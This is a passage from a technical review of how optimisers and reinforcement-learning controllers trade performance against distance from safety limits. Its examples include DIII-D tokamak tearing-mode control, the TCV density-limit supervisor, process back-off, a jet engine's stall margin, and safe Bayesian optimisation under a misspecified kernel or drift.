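Capping each margin before adding them together also removes most of the problem. With each margin capped at a target of 0.06, every y between 0.06 and 0.12 earns the full reward, and surplus margin at one limit cannot offset a shortfall at the other.

### Margin as a second objective

All of these rewards fix, before the experiment starts, how much performance a given gain in margin is worth. An experimenter who doesn't know this can treat performance and margin as separate objectives and use the optimiser to find the whole trade-off curve. The curve consists of the Pareto-optimal settings, where margin can't be increased without reducing performance. A person then picks a point on it.

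On the curve for the reactor with the rising shadow price, the first 10 K of margin would lower yield by 3.5 points and the next 10 K by 4.5. A chemist can weigh those losses against what they know about the thermostat and the damage a runaway would do. Choosing a point on the curve amounts to choosing a tightened constraint while knowing how much yield it gives up, and it works even where a weighted sum would skip the middle of the curve.

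Fusion researchers already work this way in design studies. In *Multi-objective Bayesian optimisation for design of Pareto-optimal current drive profiles in STEP* (2023), Brown, Marsden and colleagues chose microwave heating profiles for a planned British fusion reactor. Their objectives concerned the safety factor, which measures how tightly the magnetic field lines twist. It strongly affects stability but, despite its name, is not a margin. The optimiser's solutions scored higher than those of an earlier genetic algorithm, but Brown and colleagues regard the variety of solutions as the main result, because it lets designers see what each one compromises.

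*HIPED* (2025) includes an objective closer to a margin, the time until the next edge-localised mode (a burst of heat and particles from the plasma's edge). It maximises this time along with plasma pressure and two measures of density. Points on the trade-off curve with a longer time to the next burst had lower pressure and lower density relative to an empirical density limit. The paper notes that choosing one point from the curve requires weighting each objective by importance. A person can set these weights after seeing the options.

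Finding the whole curve also requires trials at the end with no margin. These are harmless in a simulator, but on real equipment each trial would again need its own safety check.

### Tearing instability and "tearability"

The most prominent physical test of such an objective took place in a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine hot hydrogen plasma so that its nuclei can fuse. Higher plasma pressure produces more fusion power but makes a tearing instability more likely.

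In a stable plasma, the magnetic field lines lie on nested surfaces. On some surfaces the lines close on themselves after a few turns, and there the plasma's electrical resistance allows them to break and reconnect into magnetic islands, a process called tearing. Heat escapes quickly across the islands. An island can also slow down, lock in place and grow until it causes a disruption, in which the plasma collapses within milliseconds. *A review of machine learning-driven studies of tearing modes* (Benjamin, Rea and colleagues, 2025) reports that tearing is the leading cause of disruptions at JET, a European tokamak, and that locked islands cause 18% of those at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. In ITER, a much larger international tokamak under construction, even a few disruptions could do irreversible damage.

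Nobody can compute the distance to this limit quickly enough to control a plasma with it. Seo, Conlin and colleagues, in *Multimodal Prediction of Tearing Instabilities in a Tokamak*, therefore trained a neural network to estimate the likelihood of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead. They call this estimate, a number between 0 and 1, tearability. The network takes five measured profiles of the plasma, such as temperature and density from centre to edge, and the proposed control settings. The training data came from 8,505 DIII-D discharges, with each moment labelled stable or unstable. On unseen data, the network ranked a random unstable moment above a random stable one about 91% of the time.

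Tearability measures how susceptible the plasma is to tearing, not its distance from a physical limit. An island needs a seed, a magnetic disturbance large enough to start it growing, and seeds occur more or less at random. In one discharge, the network predicted a tearability near 1 from about 2.5 seconds, but the plasma did not tear until 3.8 seconds.

### The DIII-D experiment

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, used this predictor to train a controller. The reward was

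R = β_N if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise.

Here β_N is the normalised pressure (the plasma pressure relative to what the magnetic field and current can support), T is the tearability, and k is a threshold. Both β_N and T are predictions for 25 milliseconds after the controller acts.

With the threshold k set to 0.5, the reward for a plasma with β_N = 2.3 is 2.3 at a tearability of 0.49 and −0.01 at 0.51. Above the threshold, pressure no longer counts toward the reward, and the controller can improve its reward only by reducing tearability. Below the threshold, the reward at a given pressure is the same whether tearability is 0.1 or 0.49. This is a capped reward with a sudden drop at the threshold, and it should work like a tightened constraint.

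In training, the controller repeatedly received a random plasma profile from past experiments and set both the total power of the neutral beams that heat the plasma and the triangularity of the plasma's cross-section. The predictor supplied the plasma's response and the reward. In the experiments, the team held the other controls fixed to imitate ITER's planned operating conditions, under which tearing is especially likely to cause a disruption.

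Two discharges under conventional control served as references. One had a target β_N of 2.3, developed a tearing instability at 2.6 seconds and disrupted at 3.1 seconds. The other had a target of 1.7 and stayed stable. The team then ran one discharge with each of three thresholds.

| Discharge | Threshold k | Behaviour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 193277 | 0.2 | Kept tearability below 0.2 until 5 s, often by cutting beam power | Large instability at 5.5 s, then disruption |
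| 193280 | 0.5 | Adjusted power and shape before tearability reached the threshold | Lasted to the planned end; pressure recovered late in the run |
| 193281 | 0.7 | Pushed pressure harder before 3.5 s, then stayed near a tearability of 0.7 | Lasted to the planned end |

The most cautious controller was the only one of the three to lose its plasma. The predictor gave about 300 milliseconds' warning, and the controller tried to cut the beam power further. But the power was already at the minimum that the operators had set to keep the plasma from dropping into a state of poorer confinement. The training had not included this minimum.

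Seo and colleagues conclude that stable operation needs an intermediate threshold. They may be right, but one discharge per threshold cannot establish this, because different random seeds could have reversed the order of the outcomes. The k = 0.2 run is better evidence that a controller can use up a margin its reward leaves out. The reward covered only tearability, so the controller kept ample margin there but used up its room to reduce the beam power, as in the two-limit example. Training with the beam-power bound in place, or rewarding distance from it, might have led the controller to use plasma shape earlier.

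The k = 0.5 run behaved as the theory of capped rewards predicts. In a reconstruction after the experiment, tearability stayed just below 0.5 until the end of the discharge. The reward did not favour lower tearability at the same pressure, so the controller let tearability rise almost to the permitted level in order to raise the pressure.

It is hard to say how large that risk was. If a tearability of 0.5 meant a 50% chance of tearing in every 25 milliseconds, a plasma would have about one chance in a trillion of lasting a second. Seo and colleagues trained the network on equal numbers of stable and unstable moments, although unstable ones are much rarer in practice, which tends to push its estimates up. The threshold therefore caps a score that ranks plasmas by risk, rather than setting a distance from the limit or a known probability of crossing it. A controller might lower the score without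 making the plasma safer.

A fourth controlled discharge added 1.8 megawatts of radio-frequency heating. An unrelated fault cut the plasma current at 3.1 seconds, and tearability briefly exceeded the threshold. The controller brought tearability back down, but the plasma eventually disrupted for lack of current. Across the session, every discharge without the controller disrupted except the low-pressure reference, while only two discharges with the controller did. The team also checked the controller on 1,000 plasma states from the database. It reduced predicted tearability in 98.6% of the unstable states and raised pressure in 90.7% of the stable ones. Because this check used the same predictor that had been used to train the controller, it shows that the controller had learned the reward but does not test whether the reward was right.

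### What the DIII-D team did next

*Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers*, by Rothstein, Seo and colleagues, revisits the experiment and adds that the controller held the plasma pressure with less beam power than the reference needed. It also presents a second controller that redirects microwave heating instead of adjusting the beams. Normally the microwaves drive current across a broad region to improve performance. When the predicted probability of tearing passes a preset threshold, the controller aims a microwave source at the surface where the island would form and drives current there to suppress it.

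In *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025), the first source switches at a probability of 10%, the second at 20%, and so on. These thresholds are not part of a reward, so there is no weighting of pressure against stability. The same control system clamps every command, including beam power, to minimum and maximum values before sending it. A controller trained without those clamps could run into the problem that ended the k = 0.2 discharge.

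Sonker, Capone and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks*, used the time until tearing as the only objective and fixed the target pressure in advance, rather than using a combined reward. They object to cutting beam power, as the reinforcement-learning controller did, because it lowers the reactor's energy output. They instead optimised where to aim the microwaves, assuming that the aim has little effect on pressure. If that holds, gaining margin this way does not reduce performance, so the shadow price of margin is zero. Any positive weight on margin then gives the same answer, and the all-or-nothing behaviour of a linear reward does no harm.

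Four of the eight discharges run by Sonker and colleagues avoided tearing, compared with 14 of 61 similar past discharges. They say eight is too few for statistical significance. At the historical rate, four or more successes in eight would occur by chance about 9% of the time. *Interpreting AI for Fusion* (2025) reports that redirecting the microwaves prevented tearing in previously unstable conditions, but its experiment spans the same range of discharge numbers, 199597 to 199607, so the two papers may not be independent evidence.

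Prediction has improved since the first controller. *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, 2026) describes a model that reliably predicts tearing more than 500 milliseconds before it starts, which gives a controller more time to move slow actuators. Benjamin and colleagues consider the proof of concept complete and see stress-testing as the next step. They caution that a power plant may lack many of the sensors and fast actuators these controllers depend on, because neutrons and cost limit what engineers can install.

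### Distance as a trigger on the TCV tokamak

The control system of the TCV tokamak in Lausanne measures distance from a limit but never rewards it. If the plasma becomes too dense for its heating and confinement, it disrupts. *Integrated real-time supervisory management for off-normal-event handling and feedback control* (Vu, Felici and colleagues, 2020) places the plasma on a map of edge density and confinement quality and computes its distance from the empirical disruption limit in real time. Unlike tearability, this distance is a geometric margin.

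A supervisor compares the distance with three thresholds. In the density-limit experiment, the plasma began in normal mode with 0.65 megawatts of heating and a fast increase in the gas supply. When the distance fell below the first threshold, the system added heating in proportion to the lost distance and slowed the increase in gas. Below the second, it switched to a recovery mode that commanded the maximum heating of 1.3 megawatts and held the gas flow constant. Crossing the third would have triggered a controlled shutdown.

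The supervisor also tracked how much of the beam's energy allowance remained, and chose the mode based on the more dangerous of the two conditions. It therefore acted on the smallest margin, since plenty of remaining beam energy could not offset a plasma close to its density limit. Operators can change the thresholds between discharges without retraining.

Above the first threshold, the system does nothing to increase the distance. It has no measure of performance to weigh against margin, so someone has to choose an operating point that balances the two beforehand. In this experiment, the operators drove the plasma towards the limit to study the approach. The heating and gas changes slowed the approach as intended, but the plasma disrupted before the distance fell to the third threshold, and the controlled shutdown never began.

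## What each method costs in performance and information

With one limit and constant noise, the three kinds of margin term lower performance by the same amount when they leave the same margin. An experimenter can tune a log barrier, an expected-cost objective or a capped reward to reach any margin that a tightened constraint could impose. In the test problem, a margin of 0.065 lowers performance by 0.065 whichever objective produced it. CVaR with a crossing cost of 0.5 and a tail fraction of 5% leaves the same margin as the expected value with a crossing cost of 10. The choice of objective matters because conditions change after the experimenter has fixed the weight.

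### The same margin under new conditions

Most objectives in the table start at a margin of 0.065. Either the slope of performance or the standard deviation of the noise then doubles, and the optimiser is assumed to know about the change. Brackets show the crossing probability per run. The CVaR objective keeps the crossing penalty of 10, so it starts at a larger margin.

| Objective | At the start | Slope of performance doubles | Noise doubles |
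|---|---|---|---|
| Tightened constraint, fixed at 0.065 | 0.065 (0.06%) | 0.065 (0.06%) | 0.065 (5.2%) |
| Tightened constraint, 3.25 noise standard deviations | 0.065 (0.06%) | 0.065 (0.06%) | 0.130 (0.06%) |
| Log barrier, η = 0.065 | 0.065 (0.06%) | 0.033 (5.2%) | 0.065 (5.2%) |
| Capped reward, weight 3 | 0.065 (0.06%) | 0.065 (0.06%) | 0.065 (5.2%) |
| Capped reward, weight 1.5 | 0.065 (0.06%) | −0.200 (100%) | 0.065 (5.2%) |
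| Expected value, crossing cost 10 | 0.065 (0.06%) | 0.061 (0.12%) | 0.121 (0.12%) |
| CVaR, worst 5%, crossing cost 10 | 0.081 (0.002%) | 0.078 (0.005%) | 0.156 (0.005%) |

For both the barrier and the expected-cost objective, the margin measured in noise standard deviations depends only on the product of the shadow price and the noise. Doubling the shadow price therefore has the same effect on the probability of crossing the limit as doubling the noise.

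The barrier gives up 0.065 in performance in all three columns, because the loss is always η when performance is a straight line, but its risk rises about ninetyfold. The noise-scaled constraint, set at 3.25 standard deviations, keeps the risk steady, but its performance loss doubles to 0.130 in either changed case. The expected-cost objective gives up 0.121 in those cases. It behaves almost like the noise-scaled constraint, but keeps slightly less margin when margin requires a larger sacrifice in performance.

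With an irreversible limit, someone would therefore have to recalculate η whenever the yield curve or the thermostat changes. A fixed tightened constraint needs resetting only when the noise changes, and the same is true of a capped reward as long as its weight stays above the slope of performance.

### Setting each weight from a physical quantity

The easiest way to set the barrier weight η is from the performance loss the experimenter will tolerate. In a convex problem, the barrier never lowers performance by more than the sum of its weights, so a chemist prepared to lose 3 points of yield can set η = 3 for a single limit or divide the 3 points among several. This doesn't ensure safety. In the 200 °C reactor, where yield rises by 0.3 points per kelvin, η = 3 leaves a margin of 10 K. If peak temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 K, the margin is only two standard deviations and 2.3%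 of runs cross the limit.

An expected-cost objective requires the chemist to express damage in units of performance. If ruining a vessel is as bad as losing 100 batches at full yield, or 10,000 points, then with the same slope and scatter the margin is 20 K, which lowers yield by 6 points. If the chemist has overestimated the damage tenfold, the correct margin is 17 K, so a rough estimate is good enough.

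CVaR also needs a tail fraction, which is harder to relate to a physical quantity. As long as crossings are rarer than the tail fraction, CVaR simply divides the estimated damage by that fraction. A fraction of 5% multiplies the estimate by twenty, which suits a chemist who thinks the damage could be that large, and it raises the margin to 23 K.

The natural input for a capped reward is a target distance from the limit. A chemist who will accept a 1% chance of crossing the limit in 100 runs needs a chance of about 0.01% per run, which requires a distance of 3.7 standard deviations, or 19 K. The weight then only has to exceed any plausible shadow price. A tightened constraint needs the same target but no weight, which makes it preferable when the target is firm.

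### Back-off and the price of robustness

Process engineers were trading profit for distance from limits long before this trade-off appeared in Bayesian optimisation. *Profitable and dynamically feasible operating point selection for constrained processes* sets the back-off from each limit to a confidence factor times the standard deviation of the constrained variable, with a larger factor for hard limits than for soft ones. To first order, the lost profit is the sum of each back-off times that limit's shadow price.

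In the paper's simulated evaporator, that estimate is close to the computed loss. The product must contain at least 35% solute, and the shadow price of that limit is $229.36 an hour per percentage point. Disturbances of 10% in the feed require a back-off to 35.26%, so the predicted loss is about $60 an hour. The computed loss is $58.65 an hour, which reduces profit from $693.41 to $634.76.

Those figures assume a controller designed together with the operating point. With the inputs held constant, the back-off grows to 39.75% and the plant loses $414.92 an hour. Reducing the scatter saves far more here than refining the objective in any way. Room at one limit can also reduce the back-off needed at another. In a second example, a controller holds a mass on a spring as close as possible to an upper position limit. Raising the maximum force from 15 to 18 newtons cuts the back-off from 0.36 to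 0.17 metres, because the extra force counters disturbances.

Other work on back-off also links control to margin. *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control* treats the best back-off as a function of the plant's dynamics, the expected disturbances and the control system. Magbool Jan and Narasimhan (2024) choose the operating point where the variables near their limits vary least.

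*The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) gave the trade-off between performance and robustness its other common name. The paper covers linear programs whose coefficients are uncertain within known ranges. Guarding against every coefficient taking its worst value at once is safe but sacrifices a lot of performance, so the user instead chooses how many coefficients, Γ, may take their worst values together. The solution stays within the limit if no more than Γ coefficients deviate. If the deviations are independent and symmetric, the probability of a violation is at most exp(−Γ²/2n) for n uncertain coefficients.

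With 100 coefficients of equal influence, setting Γ = 30 lowers that bound to 1.1% and needs only 30% of the worst-case margin. If the shadow price is constant, the performance loss is also only 30% of the worst-case loss. This saving depends on the coefficients varying independently. If one faulty thermometer shifts them all together, the bound does not apply.

### A trade-off curve measured on a jet engine

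Measured trade-off curves are rare. Seo and colleagues tried three tearability thresholds on DIII-D with one plasma discharge each, too few to trace a curve. In an older and clearer example from NASA, *Test and Evaluation of the HIDEC Engine Uptrim Algorithm*, Ray and Myers (1986) ran an F100 fighter engine on an outdoor test stand and raised its pressure ratio in steps by closing the exhaust nozzle. A higher ratio gives more thrust but brings the fan closer to stall, where the airflow through it breaks down.

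| Power setting | Increase in pressure ratio at peak thrust | Gain in thrust | Stall margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 6% | 4% | 24% |
| Intermediate | 10% | 7% | 22% |

In both cases thrust peaked when the turbine reached its temperature limit. Beyond that point the fan slowed and thrust fell while the stall margin kept shrinking. An optimiser maximising thrust would therefore have stopped well short of stall even without a margin term, because the temperature limit took effect first. The engineers also used one schedule, based on maximum power, for both power settings, and so gave up some of the thrust available at intermediate power.

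The flight tests measured the benefit of knowing the current disturbance. A conventional engine always keeps enough stall margin for the worst combination of disturbances. *Performance Improvements of an F-15 Airplane With an Integrated Engine-Flight Control System* (Myers and Walsh, 1988) describes a controller that estimated distortion in the incoming air from the aircraft's attitude and speed and kept only the margin needed at that moment. This usually freed 11 to 13% of stall margin. Thrust rose by as much as 10.5%, and the climb from 10,000 to 40,000 feet took 13% less time. The engines showed no anomalies.

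An expected-cost objective would adjust its margin similarly, from 0.065 to 0.035 if the noise in the test problem halved. The NASA controller kept a further 4% of stall margin for uncertainty. This allowance works like a fixed target, and Myers and Walsh call the figure arbitrary.

### The cost in measurements

An optimiser that has to learn the limits needs more measurements than one that knows them. Usmanova and colleagues compare upper bounds on the number of measurements needed to tune d settings to within ε of the best performance. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

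| Problem | Bound on measurements | Increase when ε halves |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, limits known | d²/ε³ | 8 times |
| Limits unknown but linear | d²/ε⁴ | 16 times |
| Convex, limits unknown (LB-SGD) | d²/ε⁶ | 64 times |
| Non-convex, limits unknown (LB-SGD) | d²/ε⁷ | 128 times |

Not knowing the limits adds a factor of 1/ε³ in the convex case. Much of that factor disappears if the limits are known to be linear, but the algorithm for that case can also measure the slopes of performance directly, which is an added advantage. LB-SGD's predecessor had a bound of d³/ε⁹, which grows 512-fold when ε halves.

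These bounds are worst-case guarantees and do not predict how many runs an experiment will need. With four settings, ε = 0.1 and every constant equal to 1, they give 16,000 measurements for known limits and 16 million for unknown ones. Usmanova and colleagues know of no lower bound for unknown limits, so a better algorithm or a tighter proof might narrow the gap between the two. SafeOpt's bound grows only as 1/ε², but its other factor depends on the kernel and can increase exponentially with the number of settings. That favours Bayesian methods for a few settings and LB-SGD for many.

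Keeping a margin reduces the number of readings needed. To come within ε of the best safe setting, LB-SGD has to reduce η along with ε, which takes it into the region where it needs the most readings. An experimenter who wants a margin of 0.065 can stop reducing η at 0.065.

Expected-cost and CVaR objectives need less extra information if the noise is Gaussian, because they need only its standard deviation. After 30 safe runs, the estimate of the standard deviation still has a 13% error, which changes the expected-cost margin in the test problem by about 0.008.

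### What the optimiser doesn't learn by staying away

Safe runs far from a limit provide little information about where it is. Suppose the experimenter in the test problem doesn't know the constraint function and fits a straight line to ten margin readings, five at each of two settings 0.1 apart. Each reading has a standard deviation of 0.02.

| Settings tested | Standard error of the predicted margin at x = 1 |
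|---|---|
| 0.90 and 1.00 | 0.009 |
| 0.84 and 0.94 | 0.015 |
| 0.60 and 0.70 | 0.045 |

The most informative pair of settings includes the limit itself, where half the runs would cross it. The other two pairs also depend more on the assumption of a straight line, because they would not reveal a bend between the last tested setting and the limit.

This uncertainty reduces performance when the optimiser uses a lower confidence bound. From readings at x = 0.60 and 0.70, the predicted margin at x = 0.94 is 0.06 with a standard error of 0.037. With β = 2, the lower bound is negative, so the optimiser has to take intermediate readings before it can accept this setting, even though the setting is three noise standard deviations from the limit.

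In *Quantum Safe-Set Bayesian Optimization for Quality Improvement in Fuselage Assembly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues deal with this by rewarding closeness to the limit early in the search. They study how to join two sections of a composite aircraft fuselage. Actuators push and pull on the edge of one section until it matches the other, but too much force can make the material fail. The constraint function is 1 minus a standard failure index, so it reaches zero when the material is predicted to fail.

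At stage s, the optimiser picks the setting with the highest value of

[s/(s + 1)] U(x) − [1/(s + 1)] |μ(x)/σ(x)|,

where U is an optimistic estimate of performance, and μ and σ are the model's mean and standard deviation for the margin. It considers only settings whose lower confidence bound on the margin is at least zero. The second term is a margin term with its sign reversed. It has half the weight at the first stage, a tenth at the ninth, and fades as the search goes on.

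Every permitted setting has μ ≥ βσ, so the ratio cannot fall below β, and the second term alone would move the optimiser to the edge of the permitted region. Settings on that edge are not necessarily close to the physical limit. A predicted margin of 10 K with a standard deviation of 4 K gives a ratio of 2.5, as does a margin of 20 K with a standard deviation of 8 K, so the term rewards uncertainty as much as proximity to the limit. The term's strength relative to U also depends on the units of performance, because the ratio is dimensionless. Recording the gap between the sections in micrometres instead of millimetres would make the term a thousand times weaker relative to U.

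If the confidence bounds hold throughout, every trial is safe. Liu and colleagues contrast this with BO-ACL, a manufacturing method that doesn't require each trial to be safe and may test settings near an uncertain boundary because the results are informative. In their case study, the new method closed the gap further than classical methods on the same budget and kept the structure within its limit. Part of that advantage comes from a quantum procedure that estimates averages from fewer samples, so the comparison doesn't show how much the boundary term contributed.

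The fuselage problem is also easier than most experiments because Liu and colleagues compute the failure index for each force setting, so scatter between runs does not affect it. In the test problem, with β = 2 and a model uncertainty of 0.01, the edge of the permitted region has a predicted margin of 0.02, and a run there has a 19% chance of crossing the limit once scatter is included. If a crossing counts as a loss of 10, that run has an expected loss of 1.9. If the result let the experimenter trim 0.01 from the margin for the next 100 runs, the gain would be only 1.0, so the run would not be worth making.

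## What happens when the model of the limit is wrong

The margins calculated so far are right only if the optimiser has the correct limit and noise level. A model can misplace the limit, understate the noise, treat the constraint function as smoother than it is, miss a slow drift or leave out a limit.

### A misplaced limit and underestimated noise

Suppose the true limit in the test problem is 0.95, but the model still places it at 1. A log barrier with η = 0.065, a capped reward with a target of 0.065 and an expected-cost objective with a crossing cost of 10 all give x = 0.935. The true margin is then 0.015, or 0.75 noise standard deviations, so 23% of runs cross the limit. CVaR over the worst 5% gives x = 0.919, where 6% of runs cross it.

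The table adds the case where the noise has twice the assumed standard deviation.

| True conditions | Crossing probability at a margin of 0.065 | Crossing probability at a margin of 0.081 |
|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 0.06% | 0.002% |
| Limit at 0.95 | 23% | 6% |
| Noise of 0.04 instead of 0.02 | 5.2% | 2.1% |
| Both errors | 35% | 22% |

The protection depends only on the size of the margin. A log barrier with η = 0.081, or a constraint tightened by 0.081, would protect the equipment exactly as well as CVaR does. Neither margin is enough if crossing the limit can't be undone. At a 6% risk per run, the chance of completing 100 runs without a crossing is about 0.2%.

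Underestimating the limit does much less harm than overestimating it. If the true limit is at 1.05, the optimiser only loses 0.05 of performance that it could have reached safely. An experimenter who is unsure where an irreversible limit lies should therefore enter a low estimate.

Unlike noise, an error in the estimated limit affects every run in the same way. Suppose the estimate is unbiased but has a standard deviation of 0.02, the same as the noise. At a margin of 0.065, the average probability of crossing the limit is then 1.1% per run. If the error changed independently from run to run, the chance of 100 runs without a crossing would be 34%. Because the error stays the same, the chance is 75%. Most campaigns would have ample margin, and the rest would probably cross the limit fairly early. A long series of safe runs is therefore some evidence that the limit is not much closer than the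 model predicts.

The choice of term matters more once new data contradict the model. If the optimiser re-estimates the noise after each run and finds it larger than expected, expected-cost and CVaR objectives automatically increase the margin, as does a reward based on the margin each run achieves. With a log barrier or a capped reward based on the intended setting, someone has to notice the change and reset the weight or target.

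New readings correct a misplaced limit only if the error is in the model's predictions. If the model predicts a peak of 190 °C in the reactor and the thermocouple shows 195 °C, any of the objective terms can use the new reading. But if the reaction actually runs away at 195 °C, or the thermocouple reads 5 K too low, the readings look normal until a batch overheats. An objective that learns from recorded losses would then keep further from the limit, but the vessel may already have been destroyed.

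### When the constraint function is less smooth than the kernel assumes

In the squared-exponential kernel, a common choice for Gaussian processes, the correlation between two settings a distance d apart is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is the length scale. If ℓ is too long, each reading affects predictions at settings too far away, and the model's estimates of its uncertainty are too low.

Setting the length scale too long can make the model overconfident. Suppose the constraint function comes from a Gaussian process with a length scale of 0.1, but the user has set it to 0.4 and has taken one exact reading. At a distance of 0.1 from that reading, the model's standard deviation is 0.25 times its value far from any data. The actual error has a standard deviation of 0.87 on the same scale, about 3.5 times as large. With β = 2, the true margin should lie below the lower confidence bound in 2.3% of cases,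 but it does so in 29%.

This weakens a barrier on the lower confidence bound, whose final margin is βσ + η/λ. Suppose that in the test problem β = 2 and the model's σ is 0.01, but the model overestimates the margin by 0.05. With η = 0.06, the optimiser leaves an apparent margin of 0.08 and a true margin of 0.03, so 6.7% of runs cross the limit. With η = 0.001, the value in Krishnamoorthy and Doyle's worked example, the true margin is −0.029 and 93% of runs cross. A fixed barrier weight therefore helps guard against errors that the confidence bound misses.

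A reward based on the predicted margin has the same error as the model that predicts the margin. A CVaR objective can also be wrong if its model of the outcomes misrepresents the tail. LB-SGD uses no kernel, but it depends in much the same way on the curvature bound it assumes.

### The bound that data cannot check

Even the right kernel is not enough for a safety guarantee. Each kernel defines a set of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and the RKHS norm measures the complexity of a function in that set. A function that varies sharply over short distances has a large norm. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a value of β that makes the confidence bounds valid at every setting and every step with probability at least 1 − δ. It can be written as

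β = B + (R/s) √(ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

B is an upper bound on the RKHS norm of the constraint function, R bounds the size of the noise, s² is the noise variance in the model, and K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of tested settings. If B is 10, β is above 10, compared with the usual 2 or 3. The safety theorem of Krishnamoorthy and Doyle uses a similar formula and requires the same B.

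No finite set of readings can establish B. The simplest function that passes through the readings gives a lower bound on the norm, but the true function could have a narrow spike between two tested settings, which could make the norm arbitrarily large without changing any reading. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that nobody can currently derive an upper bound on the norm from what engineers typically know about a system.

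Two recent methods try to estimate the norm, and both need an extra assumption. One, from *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), generates many random functions that fit the readings so far, ranks them by norm and takes one of the largest norms as B. As the readings accumulate, the random functions grow more alike and the estimate tightens. The method worked on simulated robots and a real inverted pendulum. Its guarantee assumes that the true function's norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions, which the readings cannot confirm.

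Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, instead fit the simplest function through a grid of points. As the grid gets denser, the norm of the fitted function rises towards the true norm, and they extrapolate to an infinitely dense grid. The method needs exact readings, safe access to every grid point, and a function somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. These conditions can hold when an engineer approximates a known controller on a computer, but not for a reactor that might run away.

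### How often the limits were violated

Fiedler and colleagues measured what happens when the bound is wrong. They generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10 and ran each algorithm 10,000 times on each function, for 20 trials per run. For SafeOpt, they either fixed β at the popular value of 2 or calculated it from the formula with a chosen norm bound B. The last column shows how far the algorithm progressed from the safety threshold towards the best possible value.

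| Algorithm | Runs with a violation | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.6% | 1.9% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.4% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.3% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO (slope bound only) | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.9% |

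At β = 2, the share of unsafe runs varied widely around the average, exceeding a quarter on the worst function. Users can't know in advance whether their experiment resembles that function. Setting B very high is impractical, because two-thirds of the runs never started when B was twice the correct value. A length scale four times too long also led to violations, even with the correct norm.

In a separate test with β = 2, the confidence region missed part of the function in 27% of data sets on average. That figure probably overstates the risk in ordinary use, because the readings came from settings between 0 and 1 while the check covered −2 to 2, so many of the failures may have been far from any data.

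The same problem has occurred on hardware. Stenger and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Wischnewski and co-workers reported that wrong Gaussian-process parameters caused safety violations on an autonomous racing car. Many later groups fixed the parameters before the experiment instead of refitting them as data arrived. This prevents a few early readings from producing an overconfident model, but the user still has to choose the values, and Stenger and colleagues note that it is not always clear how to choose them for a truly unknown function.

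### Assuming only a bound on slope

LoSBO, the last algorithm in the table, is Fiedler and colleagues' reply to the problem. It uses a Gaussian process to decide which settings look promising but not to decide which are safe. If a run at setting x gives a margin reading y, the algorithm may try another setting x′ only if

y − E − L|x′ − x| ≥ 0.

E is the largest possible error in a reading, and L is the steepest slope the constraint function can have. If both bounds are right, every trial is certain to be safe, even if the kernel is badly wrong. The user can also adjust β freely, because it now affects only how the algorithm explores.

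Engineers understand slopes and sensor errors much better than RKHS norms, but they can still get them wrong. Suppose a reactor run peaks at a measured 180 °C, 20 K below the limit. The reading is accurate to within 4 K, and the chemist expects the peak to rise by at most 5 K for each 1% of extra feed, so the rule allows up to 3.2% more feed. If the reaction accelerates near its runaway temperature and the slope over this step averages 8 K per 1%, the peak would rise by 26 K and the batch would overheat. Estimating the slope from earlier cool runs would miss this acceleration, and measuring it near the limit would require already knowing which settings there are safe.

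Fiedler and colleagues took the slope bound from the true functions and added 10%, so they did not test LoSBO with a wrong bound. They suggest deriving the bound from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and leave it to practitioners to judge each case. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's exploration guarantee, although it explored well in their tests.

The rule also does not account for scatter in the realised setting, so it can approve an intended setting on the limit itself, where half of the runs in the test problem would cross it. An experimenter still needs a margin term or a tightened constraint.

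As of September 2026, the field has no general solution. Stenger and colleagues write that the theoretical values of β are often conservative and depend on a correct kernel and norm bound. They also consider a valid slope bound hard to find, and suggest estimating one with a sensitivity analysis or a simulation. Of the 110 hardware studies in their review, 57 used plain Bayesian optimisation with no safety or constraint mechanism.

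### Drift

A margin can also be large enough at the start and too small later. Suppose the limit in the test problem moves inward by 0.0005 per run and the optimiser stays at x = 0.935. The margin falls from 0.065 to 0.04 after 50 runs and to 0.015 after 100. The expected number of crossings is about 0.3 in the first 50 runs and 5 in the next 50. An experimenter who checked the record after 50 runs would probably see no crossings.

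When measurements drift, more data can increase the model's error while reducing its estimated uncertainty. If the model averages 20 readings at one setting and gives old and new readings equal weight, drift makes the average margin about 0.005 too high, roughly the same as its standard error. With 100 readings, the average is 0.025 too high but the standard error is only 0.002, so a lower confidence bound with β = 2 or 3 offers almost no protection.

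Stenger and colleagues describe two ways to deal with stale data. The model can include time as an input, so that old readings count for less, or the algorithm can discard old readings, either continuously or when it detects a change. The first approach works well if the user knows roughly how fast the system changes. The second needs less knowledge of the drift, but relies more on good prior choices for the length scale and noise. Researchers have combined each approach with safe Bayesian optimisation, using a time-dependent model on a simulated drive with slowly changing friction and data resets on a real quadcopter whose dynamics changed.

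All three kinds of margin term benefit from such a correction if the sensor can detect the drift. LB-SGD already measures the margin again at each step. A risk-sensitive objective also needs recent outcomes, because drift can change the spread of outcomes as well as their average. If the threshold moves, for example because repeated heating weakens the vessel, temperature readings won't reveal it, and only a large enough original margin or a physical inspection can help.

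### A limit missing from the model

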